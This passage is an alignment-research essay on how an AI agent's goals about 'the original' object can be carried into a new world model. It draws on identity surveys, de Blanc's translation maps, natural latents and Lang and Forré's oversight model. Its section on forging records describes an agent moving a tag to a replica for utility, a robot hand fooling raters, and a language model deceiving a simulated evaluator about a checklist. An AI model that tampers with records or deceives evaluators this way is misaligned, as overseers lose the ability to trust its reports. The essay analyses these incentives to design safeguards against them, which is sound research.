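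In a second experiment, with 303 adults, Newman and colleagues tried to find out what that something was. Participants read about a New York gallery that discovers mould has damaged a painting called "Dawn" and hires a different artist in Chicago to paint an identical copy. The researchers varied how much contact the first artist had had with the canvas, whether the design was his own, and how he felt about the work. Some participants read that he thought it one of his finest achievements, and others that he had painted it for a hotel lobby and thought he had sold out (Labroots, 2014). From the research as a whole, Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy* concludes that people see art less as they see most objects and more as they see other people.

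The first experiment had only 37 participants, so it is weak evidence about how many people hold each view. It is better evidence that a designer shouldn't use one successor rule for everything in a museum. Visitors might accept a new storeroom tray as the old one but not a new bronze cast, even if both objects came from moulds.

### Two rowboats called Drifter

In the ship of Theseus puzzle, one ship has the continuous history and another has the original matter. For *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (2020), Rose, Machery and colleagues gave a modern version to 2,722 people in 22 locations. In this version, John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago. Over the years he has replaced every plank and kept the old ones in his shed. Last month he assembled the old planks into a second boat, following the original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, Suzy and Andy. Suzy thinks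 Drifter is the boat he has been repairing, and Andy thinks it is the one made from the old planks. Participants had to agree with one of them and say how certain they were, from 0 to 100 per cent.

Rose and colleagues excluded 296 people who gave a wrong answer to a question about the story. Of the other 2,426, 64 per cent agreed with Suzy, whose answer favours continuous history over matter. Both sides averaged about 79 per cent confidence.

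The results varied a lot between places. In Italy, 82 per cent chose the repaired boat. Participants in Mongolia split evenly, and those in Spain, the UK and Indonesia nearly did. Among 56 members of the indigenous Nasa people of Colombia, 71 per cent chose the old planks. So did 63 per cent of 38 Bedouin participants in Israel, although that sample is too small to rule out chance.

People who did better on a short test with tempting wrong answers were also less likely to prefer the repaired boat. Among those who got nothing right, 76 per cent preferred it, compared with 58 per cent of those with the top score. One would expect the opposite if the majority view were correct and the minority had been careless.

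*How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) argues that these results provide no evidence about whether the story is a genuine puzzle. The forced choice makes this hard to judge, because someone torn between the boats still had to pick one. British and American readers most often answer "both" when that is an option. Rose and colleagues also acknowledge that the friends' plans may have affected the answers. Someone who wants a boat for an outing may care less about its wood than a maritime museum would.

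### Derek on Venus and on Mars

Philosophers often assume that one person can't be in two places at once, and the problem of fission depends on this assumption. Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested whether ordinary people agree. In their first experiment, 100 US residents read about Derek, who steps into a "Quantum Teletransporter" at home on Earth. In one version, a figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. In the other, a second figure also steps out on Mars and hugs Derek's mother. Derek's house is empty afterward in both versions.

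Participants chose the best of four descriptions of what had happened: Derek hugged only his wife, only his mother, both or neither. In the version with two figures, 70 per cent said that he had hugged both. In the version with one figure, 86 per cent said that he had hugged his wife and someone else had hugged his mother. Since nothing physical seems to travel from Earth, these answers suggest that participants identified Derek more by similarity of form, including the form of his mind, than by sameness of matter.

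The second experiment was closer to the case of Lefty and Righty. Another 101 people read that doctors had grown new bodies from Derek's DNA. In the version with two bodies, each received half of his brain, and one woke up beside his wife while the other woke up beside his mother. This time 73 per cent said that Derek had hugged both women. Each new body contained some of Derek's brain, so this result doesn't show whether people relied on matter or form. Weaver and Turri report four further experiments in which people continued to accept that Derek was in two places, even when this lasted for a week or the two bodies changed in different ways.

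These answers count against the no-branching rule and the closest-continuer rule, both of which give nothing to two equal successors. But they don't help us choose among the other three rules, because someone who believes Derek hugged both women could still think losing one of them would be a disaster, half a disaster or hardly a loss.

Some people's answers also changed with the question. Weaver and Turri asked where Derek was at the end of the teletransporter story and let people tick more than one place. Of the 50 who had read about two figures, 28 ticked both Venus and Mars. But 35 had just said that he hugged both women, one on each planet, so at least seven of them didn't place him on both planets.

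Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, show how much can depend on the phrase "same person". They gave 301 people a story about Phineas, whose character changes after an iron spike goes through his head. Some read that he changed from cruel to kind, and others from kind to cruel. Participants first rated their agreement on a scale from 1 for Art, who thinks Phineas is still the same person, to 7 for Bart, who thinks the man after the accident is a different person. The average was 2.65 when Phineas became kind and 3.32 when he became cruel.

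When Schwenkler and colleagues then asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors, the difference disappeared. In their final sample, 93 per cent answered "one" when Phineas became kind and 92 per cent when he became cruel. Many people who said that he was less than fully "the same person" had apparently meant that he was less like his old self. A designer should therefore ask an owner how many objects there are, as well as whether they are the same. In Derek's case, this would help to distinguish people who think there is one Derek in two places from those who think there are two people with an equal right to the name.

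Names can also affect people's answers. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed 5- and 6-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the duplicate was more likely to have the hamster's physical features than its memories. According to Scientific American, about half doubted that the two hamsters would share memories, and the proportion rose to about 70 per cent when the first hamster was introduced as "Dax".

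### What the answers can't settle

All these participants relied on their everyday world model. They assumed there was a fact about which sweater had been in Pod A, and the experimenters told them what it was. Nobody had to decide what an original electron is worth after a collision. The University of Bristol quotes Hood as saying that we would still prefer the original to a copy exact "down to the atomic level". This is plausible for a blanket, which has a track that its copy lacks, but it doesn't follow for a single atom. Participants also had no reason to consider that, despite the name of Derek's machine, a real quantum teleporter could not send one unknown state to both Venus and Mars, because of the no-cloning theorem.

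A majority can also be incoherent even if each of its members is coherent. Suppose three trustees have inherited John's two boats. The first goes by continuous history and the second by the wood. The third agrees with most of Weaver and Turri's participants and thinks that one thing can be in two places. (The trustees are invented.)

| | Is the repaired boat Drifter? | Is the boat with the old planks Drifter? | Are the two boats the same boat? |
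|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | Yes | No | No |
| Second trustee | No | Yes | No |
| Third trustee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers contradict one another, because if both boats are Drifter, they are the same boat. An agent that took a separate vote on each question would adopt the same contradictory answers. To avoid this, the designer can describe several complete successor rules and ask the trustees to choose one.

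The hardest limitation to overcome is that a judgment about sameness isn't a judgment about value. Most of Gjersoe and colleagues' participants would presumably deny that the duplicate was Kennedy's sweater, but they still gave it a substantial score. Conversely, someone could agree with Suzy that the repaired boat is Drifter and still pay more for the old planks. Feelings don't settle what people value either. Women's Health Today describes an experiment in which adults showed more unconscious stress when cutting up pictures of their own attachment objects than pictures of an unfamiliar teddy, even though this did the objects no harm.

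### Guessing what an absent owner meant

One reply is that a designer has no better evidence than people's judgments about which object is the original. The owner who asked for "the original" used an ordinary word and had an everyday world model, so how people apply that word to unusual cases is evidence of what the instruction meant. A designer can learn from physics that part of the instruction no longer refers to anything, but not what the owner cared about.

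Inconsistent answers may be informative too. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* investigates whether they come from cognitive bias or from sensitivity to something real. The difference between the tool and the sculpture seems to reflect something real, since people use tools and artworks for different purposes. The effect of naming a hamster is harder to defend. A designer would want the utility function to include the first kind of difference but not the second.

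Researchers disagree about how far survey results generalise. Joshua Knobe argues that intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly robust across demographic groups, while Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call his account seriously mistaken. In the Drifter case, which boat an agent should save can depend on which group the owner resembled. Suppose the owner has died, the true Drifter is worth 10 and the other boat 0, and the agent can save only one. If the owner was typical of the whole sample, saving the repaired boat has an expected value of 6.4 and saving the old planks 3.6. If the owner was typical of the Nasa participants, the values are 2.9 and 7.1, so the agent should save the old planks.

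These figures measure uncertainty about what one person wanted, so better evidence can change them. The agent could learn more from a letter in which the owner explained why he had kept the old planks than from 2,426 strangers' answers. In the first case, learning for certain which boat he meant would raise the expected value from 6.4 to 10, so the agent should be willing to give up to 3.6 to find out before it lets either boat go.

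## Translating the utility function into the new world model

A designer who knows what the owner wanted still has to express it in terms of the new world model. The usual tool is a translation map, a function from states or histories of the new model to those of the old one. If x is a state of the new model, φ the map and U the old utility function, the agent's new utility function can assign x the value U(φ(x)).

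An agent that adopts a new world model doesn't have to translate its whole utility function. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) considers utility functions built on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects. If the function breaks down into a local term for each variable, given that variable's direct effects, then someone who adds a variable only has to write a term for it and revise the terms for its direct causes. For example, an agent that looks after a widower and his ring may have to rethink how it values the ring when it learns quantum physics, but that is no reason to change how much it values his health.

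### Building a map between two models

In de Blanc's method, a model has a finite list of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. It then produces an observation with a probability that depends only on the new state. The old and new models have the same actions and observations but can have different states.

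A new state may not correspond to any single old one, so φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. He chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other. For example, the agent can translate the present state into the old model, use the old model to predict an action's effect, and translate the result back. This should come close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold with the models' roles exchanged, and the agent should expect nearly the same observations from a state and its translation.

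De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true probability distribution with an approximate one. If an outcome is certain but the approximation gives it probability q, the mismatch is −log₂ q bits. This is 0 if q = 1, 1 bit if q = ½ and infinite if q = 0. He adds up the mismatches for all states and actions in both directions and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

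De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five positions. The best map from ten searches with random starting points matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and divided the middle position about equally between the old corridor's two inner positions. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which preserves the agent's original goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models.

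### Two states that become one

The agent in the corridor gained a state, whereas an agent whose new world model no longer tracks individual objects loses a distinction that its utility function depends on.

Suppose the old model has two states, "original left" and "original right". They look alike, and each persists while the agent waits. The new model has only one state, with an object on each side and no fact about which is the original. (This example and its variations are not de Blanc's.) Both old states must translate to the new one. In the other direction, let φ send the new state to "original left" with probability p and to "original right" with probability 1 − p.

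The old model can simulate the new one perfectly, since translating the single state, waiting and translating back always returns to that state. The observations match too. But the new model can't simulate the old one. If the agent starts from "original left", translates, waits and translates back, it returns to "original left" with probability p, whereas the old model gives a probability of 1. The mismatch is −log₂ p. Starting from "original right" gives −log₂(1 − p), so the total is

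−log₂ p − log₂(1 − p) = −log₂[p(1 − p)]

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼, so the smallest possible mismatch is 2 bits. If "original left" was worth 1 and "original right" was worth 0, the new state is worth ½. Every plan leads to that state, so every plan scores ½. If the agent has a second action that exchanges the two objects, the mismatch grows by another 2 bits and p stays at ½.

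A better search method would not help, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. Swapping the names "original left" and "original right" leaves the old model's structure unchanged, so any method that meets this requirement and gives a single answer must give both states the same probability.

A utility function that scores every plan equally gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another. If the agent also has some minor goal, such as saving electricity, it will choose plans based only on that goal.

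The method also doesn't use what the agent already knew about where the original was. If the agent had been 99 per cent sure that the original was on the left, the best p would still be ½, and p = 0.99 would raise the mismatch from 2 bits to about 6.7. A designer could instead weight each old state's mismatch by the agent's confidence in that state. The best p would then be 0.99, with a weighted mismatch of about 0.08 bits.

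Whether this is an improvement depends on why the distinction disappeared. If the new model leaves out something the agent can no longer observe, 0.99 is a sensible estimate of a fact that still exists. If there is no such fact, 0.99 only describes how confident the agent was within a mistaken model. In both cases every plan still gets the same score, so the scores don't help the agent choose between plans.

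### Adding a record

An exact map becomes possible again if the new model contains a lasting record. Suppose someone tied a tag to the original. The new model then has two states, "tag left" and "tag right", and each persists while the agent waits. The map φ sends "tag left" to "original left" and "tag right" to "original right". Under this map, each model simulates the other perfectly, and the mismatch is 0.

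If the agent can't see the tag, however, the opposite map, which sends "tag left" to "original right", also has a mismatch of 0. This map reverses the utility function, so an agent that happened to find it would preserve the wrong object.

We can rule out the reversed map only if the two models agree about something the agent can see. If the tag is visible, and the old model also represents it as attached to the original, then "original left" predicts a tag on the left. The reversed map now gives probability 0 to what the agent sees, so its mismatch is infinite and only the correct map still fits.

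Once two electrons have collided, it is too late to record which went where, and doing so during the collision would have changed the experiment.

### Why the map needs the past

A map φ that takes only the present state as input can't capture the curator's preference, for the same reason that a utility function of the present state couldn't. History h, in which the original survives, and history h′, in which the replica replaces it, end in the same state s, so U(φ(s)) can't be 1 for h and 0 for h′.

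The designer can add a reliable record to the state, as with the tag, or let the map take whole histories as its input. Theories exist of agents whose utility functions take whole histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) formulates a general class of utility functions for agents that learn from their whole history, and defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) also assigns a value to each whole trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, without assuming that this value is a sum of rewards for individual steps.

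A map on histories needs its own version of de Blanc's simulation test. Suppose the agent extends a history by one action. Translating the longer history should give the same probabilities for the old states as translating the shorter one and then using the old model to predict the action's effect. For example, if a history translates to "the day-1 stone is on the left" and the agent then slides that stone to the right, the longer history should translate to "the day-1 stone is on the right". A map that passes this test at every step does the same job as the curator's flag, but its update rule uses only what the new model contains.

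The map also needs histories that have probabilities, so it can't take as separate inputs two histories that interfere.

### Which variables are sure to carry over

De Blanc's method requires both models, but before a discovery the designer has only the old one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which parts of a model are guaranteed to have a counterpart in any other model that makes the same predictions.

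They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each use a latent variable to explain two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is one that an agent infers but doesn't observe directly. The theorem has two assumptions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that the two observations have in common, so someone who knew its value would learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

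Alice can then be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also meets a redundancy condition, meaning that she can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called "natural". For example, the temperature of a gas is approximately natural. Any reasonably large portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, knowing the details of one portion barely helps to predict those of another some distance away.

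In outline, the proof has two directions. If X₁ and X₂ each reveal the value of Alice's variable, they have that value in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so if Alice's variable is to follow from whichever variable he chooses, it must follow from each of these.

The result also holds approximately. If Bob's variable falls short of perfect mediation by ε_med bits, and each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

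To apply this to the storeroom, let Alice be the curator before the ontology shift and Bob the curator afterwards. Alice's latent variable is which stone is the original. Left and right are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Let X₂ be whatever the agent can examine on day 3. If nothing on day 3 bears any trace of the past, the whole bit remains after the agent has examined everything, so redundancy fails.

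Now suppose there are two independent records, such as a label and a camera log, and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time. After reading either one, the agent's remaining uncertainty is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

If Bob's variable fully accounts for the agreement between the two records, it leaves at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about which stone is the original. An agent that used it to choose a stone would be wrong at most about 8 per cent of the time. (These figures apply the theorem to an invented case.)

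The label and the log must be independent records. If a clerk wrote the log by copying the label, the log repeats any mistake on the label, and "which stone is the original" no longer fully explains why the two agree. The label's content does explain it, and can be read exactly from either record. The label's content is therefore the variable that is sure to carry over exactly. That is enough for a record-based utility function, but a track-based one depends on which stone is the original.

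Translation may still be possible when the condition fails, but it is no longer guaranteed. If nothing on day 3 bears a trace of the past, some models with the right predictions will have no variable that records which stone is the original. But the model the agent adopts may still have one, just as Bohmian mechanics has a path for each electron.

The theorem also gives no guarantee when the new model makes different predictions. This is a serious limitation here, because quantum theory and classical physics disagree about how often particles arrive at each detector. The designer has to choose observations on which the two models agree, such as labels and photographs. In the discussion under the online version of *Natural Latents*, a reply concedes that the theorem doesn't always hold if the two agents' predictions agree only approximately. Another explains that redundancy requires two distinct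 observations, so one record is not enough, however reliable it is. A reader also points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine. The widower who would mind a swap that left no trace is an example.

Wentworth and Lorell also describe a system that changes step by step, in which one part of the state almost never changes while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The lasting part is then approximately natural between the first state and a much later one. An engraving on a ring can be such a part, unlike the air currents around the ring.

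### A map that fits but gives the wrong preferences

Colthurst (2013) agrees that U(φ(x)) "type-checks", meaning that it accepts a state of the new model and returns a number, but he doubts that it is the utility function the agent really wants. In his example, an agent lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and values each position at its own number. It then discovers that the line really has a hundred positions, from 0 to 99. If φ divides each new position by ten and rounds down, the translated utility function is a staircase. Position 19 is worth no more than position 10, but position 20 is worth one unit more than 19. An agent that wanted to get as far along the line as possible would presumably value each new position more than the one before it.

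Someone replied that φ gives probabilities in de Blanc's method, so the translated utility is an average and can change gradually. The corridor example supports this. De Blanc's own agent valued only the right-hand end, but if the four old positions had been worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, his map would make the five new ones worth about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. Still, these values depend on how the agent can move and what it can see, and the owner might have wanted something else.

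Colthurst's remedy is to give the agent meta-preferences, or preferences about what utility function to have. The agent would consider every utility function for which each old state's value equals the average value of the new states that φ maps to it, then choose the one its meta-preferences favour. He suggests that they might favour smooth, simple or symmetrical functions.

A meta-preference for symmetry is risky for an agent that cares about an object's history. If the new model treats exchanging two stones as making no difference, the meta-preference favours a utility function that does the same. The agent would then replace its track-based function with a more symmetric, count-based one. A designer should find out whether the owner wants that before giving the agent this meta-preference.

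Colthurst also thinks the agent should rarely need to search for φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, introduced a maximum speed but explained how to combine velocities. Similarly, experiments with identical particles show that the old description of separate tracks works when an exchange is impossible, and they show where it stops working.

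### Keeping what the owner cared about

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that discovering what something is made of should not, by default, change how much we value it. He imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it, or they could decide that warmth is real, that it consists of moving particles, and that a warm summer is still better than a cold winter. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. If X turns out to consist of Y, Y should take over X's role in the utility function unless there is a reason to make an exception.

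He admits that consistency alone doesn't require this, since someone who has stopped caring about warmth can be as coherent as someone who still values it. He addresses his argument to people who haven't yet decided and who would not find it sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. De Blanc's method gives ½ everywhere in the two-state example, which is just as useless for making decisions.

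Yudkowsky's default works well for the museum's painting, which still has a track even though its electrons don't, but it is less helpful for an electron that has collided with another. Heat turned out to consist of something, whereas in standard quantum theory nothing after the collision plays the role of "the electron from A". A related idea is extrapolated volition, which is what someone would want if they knew all the facts. Arbital introduces it with the question of whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when you know there is no orange juice. A designer who offers the owner a different electron is in a similar position, and should at least say that it is a substitute.

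Yudkowsky also discusses goals that people have built on a false theory. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and concluded that caloric was the valuable thing. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they can return to their original feelings about warmth and work out what those refer to in the new theory, instead of having to look for the nearest thing to a fluid, such as electricity.

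Similarly, the widower may have come to believe that his ring is special because it contains the same electrons as on his wedding day. If he learns that there is no fact about which electrons are the same, the designer shouldn't search the new model for whatever most resembles an electron's track. His attachment began with the ring his wife wore, which is still in the drawer, and the electrons were only his explanation of why the ring mattered.

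Some explicit beliefs should be kept. Yudkowsky imagines that Alice believes in private property, then starts to worry whether anyone can own atoms, since her body constantly exchanges them with the air. Her belief never relied on a mistake about atoms, so she can keep it and accept that she owns a changing collection of them. A museum can likewise keep its rule that the original is the canvas the painter worked on, because nobody based that rule on beliefs about electrons.

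Yudkowsky suggests finding the least disruptive translation by imagining that you had always known the truth. An owner who had grown up knowing that electrons don't keep separate tracks when they collide might never have wanted to keep one particular electron through a collision, but he might well have wanted to keep one isolated in a trap. This can suggest a translation, though the actual owner may reasonably reply that he did not grow up that way and still feels he has lost something.

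### When the new model gives no answer

Suppose an electron worth 1 to its owner has collided with another in the same spin state, and there is now one electron in trap C and one in trap D. The agent can keep only trap C running at no cost, or keep both running at a cost of 0.3. The old model would have had two possible states, with the original in C or in D. Keeping both traps would preserve the original in either state. The next table compares several ways to handle the missing fact. (The numbers are invented.)

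| Treatment | Keep only C | Keep both | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two old states equally | 0.5 | 0.7 | Keeps both |
| Leave the value of C alone undefined, between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.7 | May do either |
| Successor rule: shared weights, half to each | 0.5 | 0.7 | Keeps both |
| Successor rule: at least one | 1 | 0.7 | Keeps only C |

Averaging gives the same results as shared weights, but it can mislead an agent that mistakes the ½ for a measure of its ignorance. Such an agent would reason that if it learned which trap held the original, it could keep only that trap and raise its utility from 0.7 to 1. It would therefore give up as much as 0.3 in utility for information that doesn't exist. An agent that plans entirely within the new model avoids this mistake, because no observation in that model could reveal which trap held the original.

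Leaving the value undefined is more honest, and the agent can still reject any plan that is worse than some alternative under every value the designer could fill in. For example, it would reject shutting down both traps, which is worth 0, because keeping both is worth 0.7. But it has no way to choose between keeping both and keeping only C, so an unrelated goal may determine which it picks.

The agent can use a successor rule to make that choice, provided the rule is the owner's. Suppose the agent thinks the owner is equally likely to favour shared weights or the at-least-one rule. If it doesn't ask which, its best option is to keep only C, for an expected value of 0.75. If it asks first, it can keep both in one case and only C in the other, for an expected value of 0.85. Asking is worth up to 0.1, assuming a unit of value means the same under both rules.

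Lang and Forré show how to tell whether an owner's ratings of some cases are enough to determine the value of every possible history. They assume that the owner values a history by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and that the designer tries to work out the weights from the ratings. The ratings are ambiguous if two sets of weights would produce the same ratings but give different values to some possible history. This can't happen if the designer can reproduce the features of every possible history by adding and subtracting multiples of the features that the owner believed were present in the rated cases.

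For the widower, let one feature be whether the ring is the original and another whether its papers say so. He values the original with the right papers at 10 and a copy with the wrong papers at 0. These answers don't show which feature he cares about, because the two always occur together. If he then values the original with the wrong papers at 8, the designer can infer a weight of 8 for the ring and 2 for the papers. (These numbers are invented too.)

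The owner's beliefs about each case matter because the ratings depend on them. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates pieces of code without noticing that one has a security flaw. The ratings are compatible with a utility function that rewards security flaws. If the person also rates a piece of code whose flaw they do notice, that removes the ambiguity, even though they are still wrong about the earlier one. This works only if the designer knows what the person believed when rating each piece.

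If the owner is available, the designer should ask them before choosing any of these treatments. Until the owner answers, the agent can leave the value undefined and avoid irreversible actions. Averaging is acceptable when the result would be much the same under any rule the owner might choose, but it shouldn't become the default just because it always produces a number.

### The incentive to forge records

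A translation that relies on records can change what the agent has reason to do. Suppose the new utility function is 1 if the object with the tag survives. Protecting the original subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.7. Moving the tag to a replica and letting the original go subtracts only 0.05, leaving 0.95. The agent now has reason to do something the owner never asked for, because the designer turned a track-based goal into a record-based one by using the tag in the translation.

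De Blanc raises a similar concern that an agent may try to manipulate the system that produces its reward signals. Lang and Forré describe the same incentive when people judge an AI system whose behaviour they can't fully understand. The system may learn to do what people believe is good at the expense of what is actually good. In one experiment Lang and Forré cite, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but people watching on video sometimes gave it positive feedback when it was only in front of the ball. In another, a language model altered a file and deceived a simulated evaluator into believing it had completed a checklist.

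If the original still has a track, the tag is only evidence of where the original is. The map should then take the agent's whole history as input, including anything the agent did to the tag. A history in which the agent moves the tag to the replica and lets the original go translates to "original lost". Forgery is then worth −0.05, and protecting the original is the better plan. The agent can also reattach a tag that has fallen off the original, but it gets no credit for moving the tag to the replica.

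If there is no longer a track, the tag can't be evidence of one. The owner may still agree to treat whatever has the tag as the original. The designer should then fix the date of the agreement and follow the object that had the tag on that date, so that the agent gains nothing by moving the tag later. For the two electrons, this might mean following the electron in trap C for as long as it stays isolated.

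Keeping several independent records out of the agent's reach also helps. If the agent had to alter three records and lost 0.15 utility for each, forgery would be worth only 0.55, and protecting the original would still be worth 0.7. But this is a weaker safeguard, because the agent may find an easier way to alter the records as it becomes more capable.

The owner's approval is also a kind of record, and the agent can obtain it by deception. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the person believes has happened. If someone approves because they think the robot hand has grasped the ball, the designer should count that as approval of grasping the ball. Likewise, if the widower is pleased because he believes he still has the ring from his wedding, he has approved of keeping that ring, not of being shown convincing papers.

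### Testing the finished translation

A designer should run these tests in order, because a failure near the top can make the later results meaningless.

1. Rename the new model's objects throughout a history. If the utility changes, the function still contains a label that the designer should replace with a description.
2. Choose two histories that the owner values differently, such as h and h′, and check that the map receives different inputs for them. If it doesn't, add a reliable record to the state or let the map take whole histories.
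3. Check that every history the function distinguishes has a probability. If two of them interfere, the function is asking a question that the new model can't answer.
4. Translate a state or history, let both models predict the effects of several actions, and compare the results. If there is a mismatch, find out which distinction has disappeared and whether the owner cares about it.
5. Look for other maps that fit equally well. If one of them reverses a preference, as the map for the hidden tag did, find an observation that rules it out.
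6. Compare the old and new utility functions on familiar cases that the owner could have judged before the discovery. Include goals that the discovery shouldn't affect. The owner should agree to any change.
7. Check whether the utility still varies between plans that the agent can carry out. If it has become constant, minor goals will take over.
8. List the cases in which the old function had a value but the new model gives no answer, and confirm how the owner wants to treat each one. Test any successor rule on a split, on the loss of one successor and on repeated copying.
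9. In a simulation, give the agent a cheap way to alter each record, including the owner's impression of what happened. If altering one raises its expected utility, return to the map and make it take account of how the record came about.
10. Keep the original utility function, the old model and the owner's answers. The agent may one day replace the new model as well, and a designer who had only the translation to work from would carry over any mistakes in it.
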